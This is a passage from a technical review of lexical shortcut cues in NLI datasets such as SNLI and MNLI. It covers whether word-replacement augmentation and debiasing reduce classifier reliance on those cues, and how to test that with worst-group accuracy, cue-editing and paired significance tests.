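A dataset with perfectly even label shares could still produce a biased classifier. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tested this by weighting training examples differently in the loss, without changing any text, to bring the label shares of 3,866 SNLI words closer to one third. The average deviation from one third fell from 0.057 to 0.040, with large improvements for many of the most biased words.

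They then trained RoBERTa-large on the weighted data and compared its accuracy on test examples where a cue word had its usual label with its accuracy on those where the word had another label. The model was still more accurate on the first group. The probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 10⁻¹³, compared with below 10⁻²² for models trained on the unweighted data. These probabilities measure the strength of the evidence for a gap rather than its size, so they don't show how much of the bias remained. Smaller networks that Serrano and colleagues trained from scratch were also biased, so pretraining can't be the only source.

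One possible reason is a lack of variety. The word "nobody" appears in 2,368 SNLI contradictions and only 13 other training pairs. For contradictions to make up a third of the total weight of these pairs, each of the 13 would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, and the model would still train on the same 13 pairs. Serrano and colleagues add that examples with unusual labels may be of lower quality.

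Their other reason is that balancing single words made pairs of words less balanced. In a random sample of 200 bigrams from SNLI, the average deviation rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A model can learn the old association from the phrases around a word. Word replacement has a similar weakness, because changing "sitting" in "The man is sitting on a couch" leaves "couch", which had a contradiction share of 81% in Proebsting and Poliak's sample.

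Balancing also doesn't remove the word from a model's internal representations. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and measured how easily another program could recover a cue from the networks' representations. When the label often depended on the cue, as it does with "not", the cue remained easy to recover however weakly it correlated with the label. A model needs to use "not" in combination with other words, so finding the word in its representations is poor evidence of a shortcut.

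### Meeting the label without the cue

Replacement does change a different statistic, P(w|y), the fraction of examples with label y that contain the cue. Both the originals and the copies count towards the total, but the cue is missing from some of the copies. P(w|y) therefore falls by the factor

(1 + m(1 − r)) / (1 + m)

With one copy and a replacement rate of 0.3, the factor is 0.85. "Sleeping" occurs in 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so its frequency there would fall to 2.7%, or to 1.6% if the program replaced it in every copy.

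Word replacement could help even though P(y|w) stays the same. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a simple linear model to show that spurious features and features with a stable connection to the label can play a similar role in the training data, so a classifier trained only on the original examples can't distinguish them. If a copy lacks the cue but has the same correct label, the classifier has to use something else, ideally the relation between the premise and the hypothesis.

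For SNLI the benefit is probably small, because about 97% of contradictions already lack "sleeping". The training data has too few hypotheses that contain the word and are not contradictions, and label-preserving replacement adds hardly any.

A pretrained model may gain even less. Suppose it represents each word as a vector h and learns from contradictions a direction u such that u · h adds to the score for "contradiction". If the vectors for "asleep" and "sleeping" are nearly the same, so are their values of u · h. Training on the copy with "asleep" then strengthens the same shortcut. If a model instead starts with unrelated vectors for the two words, the copy is closer to an example without the cue, at least until the model learns that "asleep" also goes with contradiction. This argument describes a possible mechanism, not a measured effect.

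Experiments on ordinary accuracy are consistent with this. Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested EDA and back-translation on six datasets with between 500 and about 8,700 training examples, and took the better of the two methods in each case. With 500 examples, average accuracy rose by 1.13 points for BERT and 0.56 for XLNet, another pretrained model, and fell by 0.14 for RoBERTa. With the full training sets, BERT gained 0.61 points and the other two gained almost nothing. For comparison, Wei and Zou had reported gains of 3.8 and 0.9 points for a network without pretraining.

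Longpre and colleagues suggest that large-scale pretraining already provides the variety that augmentation is meant to add. They looked at film reviews that the pretrained model RoBERTa classified correctly without augmentation but that an unpretrained network classified correctly only with it. A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words found nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 in random samples of the same size.

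BERT did benefit on MNLI, a more varied inference dataset. Longpre and colleagues speculate that the edits may have spread cues such as "not" more evenly across the labels. The count above makes this unlikely for synonym replacement, which keeps the labels and rarely inserts a new "not". Their experiments measured accuracy rather than reliance on cues, so the results don't show whether the explanation is correct.

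### Two kinds of counterexample

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied the effect of giving a model examples in which the cue and its usual label do not occur together. They used sequences of ten numbers instead of sentences, so they knew exactly which rule was correct. The label was 1 if a "strong" feature was present and 0 otherwise. They tried four strong features: the number 1 anywhere in the sequence, a repeated number at the start, the same number in the first and last positions, and two equal numbers side by side anywhere. The "weak" feature, which stood in for a cue word, was the number 2.

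The initial training set had 200,000 sequences, half with both features and half with neither, so looking for a 2 always gave the right answer. Jha and colleagues then added between 0 and 100,000 of each kind of counterexample:

- **Weak-only:** the number 2 is present without the strong feature, and the label is 0. The SNLI equivalent is a hypothesis with "sleeping" that is not a contradiction.
- **Strong-only:** the strong feature is present without a 2, and the label is 1. The equivalent is a contradiction without "sleeping".

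They trained 1,191 small networks, about three for each combination of amounts and strong feature. They then used a regression to estimate how each kind of counterexample affected accuracy on both kinds of test sequences. The coefficients below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in the log of the number of counterexamples.

| Added to the training data | Weak-only accuracy | Strong-only accuracy |
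|---|---|---|
| Weak-only counterexamples | 0.37 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Strong-only counterexamples | −0.14 | 0.46 |

Each kind of counterexample mainly helped with test sequences of the same kind. Replacing a cue word while keeping the label produces the SNLI equivalent of strong-only counterexamples, provided the substitute isn't also a cue. By analogy, replacing "sleeping" should help a classifier recognise contradictions that don't contain the word. It should not stop the classifier from labelling non-contradictory hypotheses that contain "sleeping" as contradictions, which is the shortcut the developer wanted to remove.

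Adding up to about 2,000 strong-only counterexamples, or 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on sequences that had the strong feature, but accuracy on those without it stayed flat or fell. Jha and colleagues interpret this as a switch from one weak rule to another. At first the networks answered 0 whenever there was no 2, and then they began to answer 1 in those cases as well. Accuracy on all four kinds of sequence rose together only with larger numbers of counterexamples, which suggests that the networks had begun to use the strong feature.

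How hard the strong feature was to learn also mattered. When it was the number 1, the networks learned it even if only about one in 10,000 sequences containing a 2 was a counterexample. When it was two equal numbers next to each other, the hardest feature, they generally failed to learn it properly even with as many weak-only sequences as sequences with both features. They stopped relying on the 2 but didn't fully adopt the correct rule. If the training data had ten or fewer strong-only examples of this feature, accuracy on strong-only sequences didn't improve with any number of weak-only examples.

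Recognising a contradiction is much harder than spotting the word "sleeping", so SNLI resembles the hard case in that respect. But SNLI already has many contradictions without "sleeping", whereas Jha and colleagues' initial data had no strong-only examples. They also did not test pretrained models, which may learn the correct rule more easily, and real text has many cues instead of one. They warn that testing only on examples like the added ones will probably overstate the benefit, and that overall accuracy can rise even when accuracy on one kind of example falls.

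## Testing reliance on the cue and ordinary accuracy

The word "sleeping" occurs in only about 1% of SNLI hypotheses, so a classifier could stop using it altogether with almost no change in overall accuracy. Developers therefore need tests that single out the cue. The five tests below are ordered from the weakest evidence about the trained classifier to the strongest. The later tests also take more work, since the last two require new sentences.

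### Hypothesis-only accuracy

Suppose a hypothesis-only model's test accuracy is 69% after training on the original data and 66% after training on the enlarged data. The enlarged data are then less useful for guessing labels from ordinary hypotheses. A weaker link between cue words and labels could explain this, but wrong labels and garbled sentences in the copies would have the same effect.

A classifier that also sees the premise may ignore much of what the hypothesis reveals about the label. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa on SNLI once with the hypotheses alone, reaching 70% accuracy, and once with both sentences, reaching 91%. They ask readers to imagine a person learning a task from exercises with the relevant context removed. That person has to rely on the cues, but might have learned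 the task properly from complete exercises.

A low hypothesis-only score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance because every hypothesis occurs equally often with every label, but a model given both sentences can read the answer from the premise.

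Testing a premise-only model would expose that trick, so Feng and colleagues made a second version in which the label depends on code words in both sentences. Code word A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, contradiction if it contains F, and neutral if it contains D. Other combinations work the same way, and no code word alone reveals the label.

Cues of this kind also exist in the real SNLI. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.10% to 74.6%. Given the word "camera", for example, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in SNLI premises smile at cameras. A hypothesis-only score could therefore fall while the full classifier switches to relying on a cue spread over both sentences.

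### Accuracy where the cue misleads

The next test uses only examples that contain the cue but don't have its usual label. Suppose a test set has 200 pairs whose hypothesis contains "sleeping", of which 172 are contradictions and 28 are not. A classifier that gets 168 of the 172 and 14 of the 28 right has an accuracy of 91% on all 200, but only 50% on the 28 that this test uses.

Those 28 pairs may be difficult for other reasons, so the type of error matters too. If the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" for 12 of the 28 (43%), but for only 4% of the non-contradictions without the word, the word is a likely cause of these errors.

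Developers can also construct misleading examples, as Zhou and colleagues did by reversing the pattern for "honestly". They had planted the word more often in Yelp reviews with higher ratings, and BERT's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 36.4% under the reversed pattern. When they repeated the experiment with 15 interchangeable phrases, such as "frankly speaking", accuracy on the emotion texts fell from 91.0% to 50.2%, a smaller drop than with "honestly" alone.

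Spreading a cue over synonyms weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. BERT even learned a cue made of whole categories, the names of countries and cities. Its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 33.7% when Zhou and colleagues reversed that pattern, even though the place names in the test texts did not appear in the training texts. A developer who replaces "sleeping" with "asleep" should therefore run this reversal test on both words.

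### Worst-group accuracy

A classifier can pass the previous test by overcorrecting. If it predicts "contradiction" less often when "sleeping" appears, it will do better on the 28 misleading examples and worse on the 172 others. Worst-group accuracy detects this overcorrection. The developer divides the test set by label and by whether the cue is present, and reports the lowest accuracy of any group. The table continues the example above.

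| Group | Size | Original classifier | Overcorrected classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping", contradiction | 172 | 98% | 60% |
| "sleeping", other label | 28 | 50% | 89% |
| no "sleeping", contradiction | 3,128 | 88% | 88% |
| no "sleeping", other label | 6,672 | 90% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 50% | 60% |
| All examples | 10,000 | 89.3% | 88.8% |

Accuracy where the cue misleads rises by 39 points, but worst-group accuracy rises by only 10.

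A milder form of this trade-off appears in *UNMASK*'s experiments on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. When one of the paper's debiasing methods used *UNMASK*'s own list of cues instead of lists from three simpler search methods, the resulting classifier was more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight demographic groups but less accurate on toxic ones.

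The worst group is often tiny. In *UNMASK*'s tests on MNLI, it consisted of 87 neutral pairs with negation. Three debiasing methods for RoBERTa had the same average score on this group, 77.01%, because each got an average of 67 pairs right.

### Consistency on contrast pairs

A contrast pair consists of two nearly identical examples with different correct labels. For example, a premise that describes a man asleep on a sofa entails "The man is sleeping", while a premise that describes him inspecting a uniform contradicts it. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both examples right. A classifier that ignores the premise must give both examples the same answer, so its consistency is zero even if its accuracy is 50%.

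Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI premises in this way, leaving the hypotheses unchanged. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, because those were the most likely to contain cues. One edit moved a girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara, which changed the label of the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" from contradiction to entailment. One researcher wrote each edit, and the other labelled the result without seeing the intended label.

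RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, got about 73% of the edited examples right, while the word-counting model got 16%. RoBERTa must therefore have been using the premise in many cases where the hypothesis alone suggested an answer. It got 90% right when the edit turned a contradiction into an entailment, but only 42% when it turned a neutral pair into one. Each type of edit had only 50 examples, so the 42% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but it is still clearly lower than RoBERTa's accuracy on the other types.

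Srikanth and Rudinger report accuracy on the edited examples but not consistency, the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both the original and the edited version right. Consistency would be the same or lower. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 originals and 73 of the edited versions right, it may have got both right in anywhere from 63 to 73 pairs, so developers should count these pairs directly.

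Contrast pairs hold the hypothesis fixed, so its length and difficulty can't explain a failure. But they don't show which word caused it, because every word of the hypothesis appears in both examples.

### Editing the cue out

The most direct test removes the cue from a text, keeps the correct label, and measures how the classifier's prediction changes. If y is the label that usually accompanies the cue, the change for one text is

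Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text)

Suppose that on four hypotheses, a classifier's probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.95 to 0.90, from 0.90 to 0.60, from 0.85 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.93. The average Δp is −0.11, but most of it comes from the second example. A paired t-test divides the average by its standard error, here 0.0625, to give t = −1.8. With four examples, t would have to be below about −3.2 to be significant at the 5% level, so this result could easily be due to chance.

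*UNMASK* applies this test automatically. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, first proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a line of code that checks whether a text contains it. On MNLI it proposed 625 patterns, and statistical filtering reduced them to ten. *UNMASK* then verifies each cue in four steps:

1. **Screen it.** Take the examples that have the cue but a different label, and check whether the classifier predicts the cue's label more often than it does on examples without the cue.
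2. **Edit it out.** GPT-4o makes a small change that removes the cue and preserves the label. Its instructions reject edits that merely swap the cue for a synonym.
3. **Check the edit.** The code confirms that the pattern is gone. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without seeing the intended label, and GPT-4o tries again if an edit fails.
4. **Compare the predictions.** The cue counts as used if its removal lowers the average probability of the label by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

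A person who audited 100 accepted edits found that 94 preserved the label and 98 removed the cue.

BERT used nine of the ten MNLI cues and RoBERTa used six. Each model used the same cues with all three random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training). The table shows five of the cues.

| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average Δp for BERT, in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
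| More than two words shared by both sentences | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "is" or a similar word in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

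All ten cues passed the first step for both models, but four then failed the editing test for RoBERTa, which suggests that something else about the examples caused the errors. This is a good reason to treat accuracy on examples where the cue misleads as weaker evidence than the result of an edit.

The cue that neither model used, according to *UNMASK*, has the highest odds ratio of the ten, and the paper treats this as evidence that a strong correlation in a dataset need not become a shortcut. The evidence is weak for BERT. The average change was almost the same as for negation, but only 27 edited pairs were available, and the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. It would be fairer to say only that BERT was not shown to use the cue.

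On film reviews, none of the tested words counted as a shortcut. *UNMASK* found ten patterns in each of two collections, mostly lists of words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Five patterns in one collection and eight in the other had enough examples to test, and removing these patterns changed BERT's predictions by less than one percentage point on average. *UNMASK*'s explanation is that sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to detect, whereas negation is logically separate from contradiction.

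That explanation is incomplete, because insults are also good evidence of toxicity, yet BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 67 points when *UNMASK* edited words such as "idiot" and "stupid" out of online comments. This was the largest effect of any cue. A simpler explanation is that a positive review usually contains plenty of other praise, so BERT doesn't need any particular word. The film results also come from one model and one seed.

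*UNMASK* usually removes all the cues in a text at once, so Δp is an upper bound on the effect of each one. An edit can also change other properties of the text, such as its length.

Replacing "sleeping" with "asleep" would be a poor edit because a classifier may treat the two words alike. If the premise describes a man inspecting a uniform, changing the hypothesis to "The man is mowing a lawn" removes the idea of sleep and still contradicts the premise.

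### Reporting gains and losses together

*UNMASK* reports gains on the cue tests and changes in ordinary accuracy. For inference, it tests shortcut use with HANS, a set of premise-hypothesis pairs whose hypotheses consist of words from the premise. About half of the hypotheses don't follow from the premise, so a classifier that always answers "entailment" scores about 50%.

| Task, with BERT | Measure of shortcut use | Ordinary training | After debiasing | Ordinary accuracy |
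|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | accuracy on HANS | 52.41% | 64.99% | 84.61% on MNLI, changed by at most 1.2 points |
| Toxicity | worst-group accuracy | 58.97% | 71.84% | 92.59% before, 90.99% after |

The toxicity classifier gained 12.87 points on its worst group and made 16 more mistakes per 1,000 comments overall. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious it is to remove harmless comments and to miss toxic ones.

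The 12.58-point gain in the overall HANS score understates the improvement on misleading pairs, where accuracy averaged over the three types rose from about 5% to 37%. The debiased model still gets most of these pairs wrong.

*UNMASK* used different methods to get the two results. For inference, it used product-of-experts training, in which a simple model is given only the cues and the main model learns what the simple one can't. This training also gave extra weight to rare combinations of cue and label. For toxicity, it retrained only the classifier's last layer on groups of equal size.

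Retraining the last layer worked badly on MNLI. It made the classifier less sensitive to the cues, reducing the average effect of editing them out by 62%, but ordinary accuracy fell by 3.4 points, and accuracy on neutral pairs with negation fell from 62% to 38%. The editing test alone would not have shown these losses.

### Moving to a hidden cue

A classifier that stops relying on one shortcut may start relying on another. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) tested this with six artificial datasets, each containing a known cue that the debiasing method targeted and a hidden cue that it didn't. In one dataset, BERT had to classify whether two sentences of the form "What the group hate most is the sickness" ended in synonyms or antonyms. The known cue was the verb, since "like" appeared with synonyms and "love" with antonyms. The hidden cue was whether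 the two sentences opened with the same phrase, which they did for synonyms but not for antonyms.

Reliance on each cue was measured by how often the model's prediction agreed with it. With two labels, an agreement rate of 0.5 means the cue has no influence, and 1 means the model always follows it. The debiasing method used here gives less weight to training examples that the known cue makes easy to classify.

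| | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the known cue | 0.902 | 0.486 |
| Agreement with the hidden cue | 0.750 | 0.999 |
| Accuracy on examples with neither cue | 67.6% | 67.1% |

The model had switched almost entirely from the known cue to the opening phrase, and was no better at recognising synonyms. A developer who tested only the known cue would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

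Both this method and product-of-experts training increased agreement with the hidden cue on all six datasets. A third method, which makes the model less confident on examples with the known cue, did so on only three. The datasets had at most two cues, so the increase may be larger or smaller in real text. Ravichander and colleagues also found that removing the only cue didn't make a hard commonsense task learnable. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 53%, close to guessing.

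These methods don't change the words of the training texts, but word replacement carries a similar risk because the substitutes can become cues. Developers should also run the tests on any word that is more strongly linked to a label in the enlarged training set than in the original.

### How much of a difference could be chance

Small differences between two classifiers may come from the particular examples in the test set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats those examples as a random sample from a much larger population. For accuracy p on n examples, the standard error is

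SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If two classifiers are tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When both classify the same examples, a paired calculation is usually more precise. Let dᵢ be 1 if only the augmented classifier gets example i right, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. With d̄ as the average of these values,

SE_paired = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)))

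The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose the results on 10,000 examples are as follows:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented classifier right | 8,525 | 325 |
| Augmented classifier wrong | 275 | 875 |

The accuracies are 88.5% and 88.0%, a difference of 0.5 points. The unpaired formula gives this difference a standard error of 0.46 points and an interval from −0.4 to 1.4, which includes zero. The paired formula gives a standard error of 0.24 points and an interval from just above 0 to 1.0. Pairing reduces the standard error because the two classifiers classify mostly the same examples correctly.

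McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard one for paired classifiers, uses only the examples on which they differ:

χ² = (325 − 275)² / (325 + 275) = 4.17

This is slightly above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Card and colleagues also estimated the smallest improvement over the best model of the time that a test would detect with 80% probability. On MNLI's 9,796 matched test examples, it was 0.67 points. A developer who finds no significant loss of ordinary accuracy on a test set of that size may therefore have missed a loss of half a point.

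Cue tests are far less precise because they use fewer examples. With 87 examples and an accuracy of 62%, the standard error is 5.2 points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction.

SNLI needs one more correction, because several hypotheses share each caption and their results may be related. Miller handles such groups by adding up the deviations within each one before squaring:

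SE_clustered = (1/n) √(Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄))²)

Here c indexes the captions. On three language-model benchmarks with grouped questions, corrected standard errors for single scores were 1.1 to 3 times as large as uncorrected ones.

### Several seeds and a control with unaltered copies

Retraining a model with another seed can change its use of shortcuts much more than its ordinary accuracy. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. Accuracy on MNLI's development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A developer who trains each classifier only once could easily mistake a lucky seed for the effect of augmentation.

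*UNMASK* reported a gain of 12.58 points on HANS over three seeds, with standard deviations of 4.44 points for the debiased model and 1.65 for the baseline. These figures give a rough 95% interval of 3 to 22 points for the gain, so the improvement is probably real, but three runs are too few to establish its size. For the gain in worst-group accuracy on online comments, the same calculation gives an interval of about 9 to 17 points.

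Even with more seeds, a developer still needs the standard error over test examples. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if each model repeats its own answers on every run, another set of 100 questions could reverse their order. The developer can average each example's score over the seeds, apply the paired formula to those averages, and report the variation between seeds separately.

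The comparison also needs a control for the amount of training. Adding one copy of every example doubles the training steps per pass through the data, which could change the classifier even if the new words have no effect. *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* (Piedboeuf and Langlais, 2024) tested this by adding unaltered copies. They trained BERT on about 10 or 20 examples from each of five classification datasets, added ten new texts per example, and averaged the scores over 15 runs.

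| Added to the training data | Average score, 10 examples | Average score, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| Unaltered copies | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Texts altered by EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 |
| Real additional examples | 66.1 | 70.7 |

Altering the words gave almost the same results as repeating them unchanged. Piedboeuf and Langlais conclude that earlier studies had trained their baselines too briefly, and that augmentation helped mainly by prolonging training. Their experiments measured ordinary performance on very small datasets, so the effect may differ on a dataset the size of SNLI.

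For the cue tests, a developer should train a third classifier on the original data plus as many unaltered copies as the augmented data has altered ones. If this classifier relies on "sleeping" as little as the augmented one does, the lower reliance can't be attributed to the replacement words.

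## What experiments with word replacement found

Nguyen tested substitutes from all three sources on SNLI and reported higher accuracy and less bias. Both improvements are small, and the reduction in bias may not be real. On other tasks, researchers have more often found that ordinary accuracy stayed the same or fell. Only a few tested anything close to reliance on cues, and their results were mixed.

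### Five methods on SNLI

Nguyen altered only the hypotheses and added the altered copies to the original training data with their labels unchanged. Besides the four word-level methods described earlier, Nguyen tested one that replaces random characters, which produces misspellings. For each version of the data, Nguyen fine-tuned ELECTRA-small once on full pairs and once on hypotheses alone. Every model trained for about 12,800 steps of 256 examples, and Nguyen used the development set to choose which saved version of each model to test.

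| Copies added | Full pairs | Change | Hypothesis only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.32% | | 69.37% | |
| Misspellings | 88.74% | +0.42 | 69.29% | −0.08 |
| word2vec neighbours | 88.62% | +0.30 | 68.23% | −1.14 |
| PPDB synonyms | 88.98% | +0.66 | 69.59% | +0.22 |
| WordNet synonyms | 88.84% | +0.52 | 69.24% | −0.13 |
| tf-idf samples | 88.56% | +0.24 | 68.81% | −0.56 |

All five methods raised the accuracy of the full model. Longer training can't explain this, because every model trained for the same number of steps. But Nguyen compares all five with a single baseline model, so if that model happened to perform poorly, every method would seem to help.

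The baseline looks low. With the same kind of model and no augmentation, Zhenyuan Lu's *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* reports 89.20%, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports 89.30%, and Román Jaimes got 89.4%. All three scores are higher than Nguyen's best result with augmentation. Their training settings may have been better, but if so, the settings raised the score more than any of the five methods did.

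The largest gain was 0.66 points, with PPDB. Its unpaired standard error on SNLI's 9,824 test pairs is 0.45 points, which gives a 95% interval of −0.2 to 1.5. Misspellings helped more than word2vec or tf-idf even though they introduce no new words, so the gains, if real, may have little to do with finding good substitutes.

### Did the bias fall?

Nguyen measures bias by hypothesis-only accuracy and concludes that augmentation reduced it by up to 1.14 points, or 112 of the 9,824 test pairs. Before augmentation, the hypothesis-only model scored about 35 points higher than always choosing the most common label would. Replacement with word2vec neighbours removed about 3% of that advantage.

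Even this drop could be due to chance. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 0.66 points, which gives a 95% interval from −2.4 to 0.2. The other word-level methods changed the score by 0.56 points or less, and PPDB changed it in the wrong direction.

A paired calculation might give a clearer answer. If exactly one of the two models were right on 15% of the test pairs, the standard error would be 0.39 points. The interval would be −1.9 to −0.4 for word2vec, which excludes zero, and −1.3 to 0.2 for tf-idf, which includes it. The paper gives only overall accuracies, so readers can't do this calculation with the real results. A paired calculation would also leave out the variation between training runs, and Nguyen reports no repeated runs.

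Hypothesis-only scores vary widely between studies that use no augmentation at all:

| Study | Model | Hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Lu | ELECTRA-small | 69.76% |
| Nguyen | ELECTRA-small | 69.37% |
| Román Jaimes | ELECTRA-small | 61.6% |
| *Product-of-Experts Training* | ELECTRA-small | 57.7% |
| Proebsting and Poliak | BERT | 72% |
| Proebsting and Poliak | naive Bayes, which only counts words | 64% |

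The four ELECTRA-small scores span 12 points, more than ten times the largest effect Nguyen found. Most of that spread must come from differences in how the researchers trained their models, so it does not measure chance variation within one study.

Even a real drop in the hypothesis-only score would not necessarily mean weaker cues. Word2vec and tf-idf, the methods most likely to insert unrelated words, lowered that score the most and raised the full model's score the least. This would happen if their copies were worse training examples for both models. Weaker cues are a less likely explanation, since copies that keep their labels hardly change the label shares of common words.

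The fixed number of training steps may have contributed to the word2vec result. It amounts to about six passes through the original data, but only three through the augmented data if Nguyen added one copy of every pair. The augmented models would then have seen each original hypothesis half as often. The WordNet and PPDB models had the same disadvantage and their results barely changed, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

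Most importantly, Nguyen did not test whether the full model relied less on cues. Comparing the full models on hypotheses with "sitting" that are not contradictions would have directly tested their reliance on one of Nguyen's own cues. Nguyen also replaced words at random, so the experiment provides little evidence about what targeted replacement could achieve. And as Feng and colleagues showed, a hypothesis-only model can't detect cues that involve both sentences.

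### Synonyms combined with templates

Lu also trained ELECTRA-small on SNLI, but added two kinds of new examples at once. For the first kind, Lu made two copies of each hypothesis and replaced some of the words with synonyms from WordNet. For the second, Lu used rules from CheckList, a collection of tests that generates short texts from templates and specifies how a classifier should respond to them. Lu used these rules to generate two more hypotheses for each premise, for example by adding a positive phrase, a web address or a different name.

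Accuracy rose from 89.20% to 89.79%. This gain could be due to chance, since the unpaired standard error of the difference is 0.44 points on the standard test set. Lu measured hypothesis-only accuracy before augmentation but not after it, and instead ran 13 CheckList tests on both models. The failure rate fell on nine tests and rose on four. The table shows all four increases and five of the decreases.

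| CheckList test | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Expected something good, but it wasn't | 100.0% | 5.8% |
| Negated negative word, such as "isn't nasty" | 100.0% | 14.2% |
| Negated neutral statement | 100.0% | 33.4% |
| "Used to" should weaken the sentiment | 67.1% | 28.1% |
| Single positive words | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Different name in the same sentence | 8.5% | 19.6% |
| Added web address or user name | 54.4% | 62.2% |
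| Past opinion against present opinion | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| Author's opinion against other people's | 51.6% | 53.2% |

Lu lists the change for past and present opinions as −2.3 points, an improvement, but the failure rates show an increase of 2.3.

We can't tell from these results what the synonyms contributed, because Lu didn't train a model with only the synonyms or only the templates. The templates are more likely to have caused the large improvements, because CheckList's rules can produce training examples that closely resemble its tests, while WordNet synonyms don't add negation to a sentence. Separating the effects would require four models: one with neither addition, two with one addition each, and one with both.

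The tests are also a poor fit for the task. They come from sentiment analysis, and many of the texts are complaints to airlines. The expected answers are "positive", "negative" and "neutral", whereas an inference model classifies how two sentences are related. "The plane isn't nasty" can't follow from or contradict anything without a premise. Both tasks use the label "neutral", but it means something different in each.

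The failure rates before augmentation seem to result from this mismatch. A program that guessed randomly among three labels would fail about two thirds of the time, but Lu's original model failed every example in four of the five negation tests. It may have given one answer to nearly all of these texts, and the new examples may have taught it which answer the tests expect. That would lower the failure rate without improving its inference.

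The tests with changed names and added web addresses avoid some of the problem, because they only require the prediction to stay the same. The augmented model failed both kinds of test more often, even though Lu's changes to the training data had included varying names and web addresses.

### Ordinary accuracy on other tasks

Most other experiments with word replacement used EDA, which also inserts, swaps and deletes words at random, so their results don't show the effect of synonym replacement alone. Deleting a "not" or swapping the subject and object can change a sentence's meaning more than a poor synonym does.

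Longpre and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of ordinary accuracy. They modified EDA so that a synonym had to match the original word's part of speech. For each model, dataset and method, they tried 30 training configurations with three seeds each, trained the best configuration with 20 seeds, and averaged the test scores of the ten runs that did best on validation data. They treated EDA and back-translation as separate methods, each with as much tuning as the unaugmented baseline. The average gains were small, but BERT gained more on MNLI:

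| MNLI training pairs | BERT, no copies | BERT, EDA | BERT, back-translation | RoBERTa, no copies | RoBERTa, EDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.29% | 50.03% | 49.23% | 63.30% | 61.15% |
| 1,000 | 54.18% | 56.92% | 58.15% | 73.18% | 71.09% |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 64.88% | 66.46% | 77.94% | 72.59% |
| 3,000 | 65.92% | 67.04% | 68.84% | 77.69% | 78.60% |
| About 8,000 | 72.90% | 73.85% | 74.25% | 83.04% | 83.50% |

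EDA raised BERT's accuracy by 2.7 points with 500 training pairs but by only about one point with 8,000. SNLI has nearly 70 times as many pairs as that larger set. RoBERTa lost accuracy with EDA at the three smallest training sizes, although its runs with 2,000 pairs varied widely. Across all the datasets, RoBERTa was significantly better without augmentation in 28% of the comparisons.

The BERT results also count against Longpre and colleagues' idea that the edits helped by spreading cues such as "not" more evenly across the labels. Back-translation helped more than EDA at four of the five sizes, even though a good translation keeps both the negation and the sentence's label.

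Two 2025 studies used EDA as a baseline for newer methods. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested EDA with four models on two sets of film reviews and two inference datasets. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, rose in four and stayed the same in one. The table gives the changes in points.

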